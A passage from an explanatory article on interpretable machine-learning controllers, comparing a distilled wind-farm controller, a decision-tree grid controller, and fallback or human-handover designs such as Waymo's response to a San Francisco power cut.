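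The change did not make routing less arbitrary for individuals. If F is the share of equally good models whose rules decide a person's case, the researchers measure arbitrariness as

1 − 2·|F − ½|

This measure is 0 when all the models route the person the same way and 1 when they split evenly. It stayed about the same after the gaps between groups had closed.

An analyst could use the same gap to study rare conditions by comparing the rules' coverage of cases with no unusual inputs, with one, and with several. Jabbar Zare's team considered only one personal attribute at a time and left combinations for later work. For rare combinations, the gap would be more useful as a warning than as a target, because forcing it to zero could make simple rules decide cases they handle badly.

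### Copying a wind farm's controller

Another approach is to train a readable model to copy the opaque one. The readable model then makes every decision, so there is no need to route cases between the two. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) tried this on data from Norther, a 370-megawatt wind farm off the Belgian coast.

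The farm sells its forecast output a day ahead. For each 15-minute period, it then pays or receives a price for the difference between what it sold and what it produced. When the grid has too much power, this price can be negative, and the farm then earns money by producing less than it sold, which also helps the grid. But the price is final only after the period ends, and a farm this large can change it through its own actions.

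The opaque controller was a neural network that learned by trial and error in a simulator. The researchers recorded its choices and trained EBMs to reproduce them. The full EBM had five single-input curves and ten pair terms. Experts then cut it to one curve and six pair terms whose effects they could justify to the grid operator. One term they removed would have made the farm continue in the direction of its own forecast error, whatever the grid needed. They replaced it with a pair term that avoids this.

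The table gives results for the last six months of 2023, in euros per megawatt of capacity per 15-minute period.

| Controller | Average cost | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | 211.77 | 73.01 |
| Price threshold | 1.47 | 197.53 | 129.73 |
| Decision tree, three levels | 0.75 | 193.24 | 116.04 |
| Full EBM | 0.36 | 193.24 | 99.00 |
| Expert EBM | 0.63 | 193.24 | 73.01 |
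| Expert EBM, weighted by value | 0.58 | 193.24 | 73.01 |
| Opaque network | 0.21 | 195.85 | 114.27 |

The opaque network cut the average cost by 93%, and the weighted expert EBM cut it by 82%. For the whole farm, the difference is about €13,000 a day. Most of it came from the experts' changes, which added 0.27 to the average cost. Replacing the network with the readable full EBM had already added 0.15, and weighting later reduced the cost by 0.05. Copying also loses some of the network's behavior whether or not the copy is readable. LightGBM, an opaque model, reproduced the network's choices with an R-squared of only 0.72, compared with 0.61 for the full EBM.

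The largest losses were almost equal, but this is weak evidence that the readable controller is safe in extreme conditions. Bruninx and colleagues explain that every controller loses money in some situations, such as when the price is high and the wind is weaker than forecast, because the farm cannot produce the missing power.

The expert EBMs missed the largest gains. Their best period brought in €73 per megawatt, the same as the best period with no control, while the network's brought in €114. Readability alone cannot explain this, because the price threshold, the simplest controller, had the largest gain in the table. Each of these figures comes from a single period out of about 17,700, so a steadier comparison is the gain exceeded in the best 5% of periods, which was €15.30 for the network and €13.92 for the weighted expert EBM.

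Ordinary copying minimises the average squared difference between the two controllers' actions, so a rare but valuable action counts no more than a routine one. The researchers tried to correct this by giving more weight to cases where the network earned more than the price threshold would have. Average cost fell by 8%, but the largest gain did not change, possibly because they capped extreme values before calculating the weights. The cap was meant to keep training stable, but it also limits the influence of the rarest and most valuable cases.

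The EBM also revealed something about the network it copied. Its price curve showed a sharp cut in output when the estimated price was between −€150 and −€200 per megawatt-hour, sharper than at even lower prices. The researchers had expected the opposite. They found that the network did the same, and that the final price was more likely to be negative when the estimate was in this range.

### Copying only the difficult moments

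Designers can also choose which situations the copy learns from. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network to reroute electricity in a small simulated grid. They then fitted a decision tree with 100 end points to the network's choices, using only moments when at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit.

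The tree kept the grid working for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test runs, compared with 37 for the network it copied and 3 when nobody intervened. A checkable model can therefore do well under stress if its training concentrates on stress. But the network's training was incomplete, and it chose partly at random among actions that it rated highly, whereas the tree always made the same choice in the same situation. The comparison would be fairer if the network always took its top-rated action.

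The tree also briefly pushed one line above 120% of its limit in a run that it completed. Dmitruka and Freivalds therefore recommend falling back to cautious operation in situations unlike the training data.

### Stopping or calling a person

A system can also refuse to decide a hard case and then stop, take a cautious action or ask a person. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that the share of cases refused does not show what happens to them afterwards, so that share alone is not enough to judge the arrangement.

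Refusal works best when a simple fallback action is acceptable in almost any situation. The wind farm can fall back on producing what it sold and accept a higher average cost. The simulated power grid has no such fallback, because leaving it alone usually led to a blackout within three weeks. A hospital can admit a pneumonia patient whose risk is unclear, but only while it has free beds.

A driverless car can often pull over. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), German law requires it to do so when it reaches a system limit, has a fault that impairs its driving or reaches the edge of its permitted operating range. A remote operator must then assess the situation. But *Automated vehicles* (2026) warns that a stop on the hard shoulder can become dangerous as traffic changes, and proposes that cars drive only where they could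 stop with acceptable risk.

An extreme event can make the fallback fail for many cars at once. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reports that a surge of requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections.

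Suppose a company runs 500 cars, each car requests help once every five hours, and each request takes a person two minutes. Four people can handle the resulting 100 requests an hour. If a power cut makes each car request help every half-hour, the company needs 34 people. If it staffs for the average rate, it will have too few people in the conditions it employs them to handle. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they need help less often.

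A forecaster must either issue a flood warning or withhold it, and waiting for more information means withholding it for now. Suppose a warning causes 1 unit of harm through disruption, and a flood without a warning causes 20 units more harm than a flood with one. Issuing a warning is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 1 in 20. If the model gives no estimate of that chance, the forecaster still has to judge whether it is above 1 in 20, with less information and perhaps little time.

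The forecaster could issue a warning whenever the model gives no estimate. But a model that gives no estimate on 5% of days would trigger about 18 warnings a year, and if the river floods once in ten years, nearly all of them would be false. An uncertain estimate of the chance of a flood is therefore usually more useful than no estimate, as long as the forecaster knows how uncertain it is.
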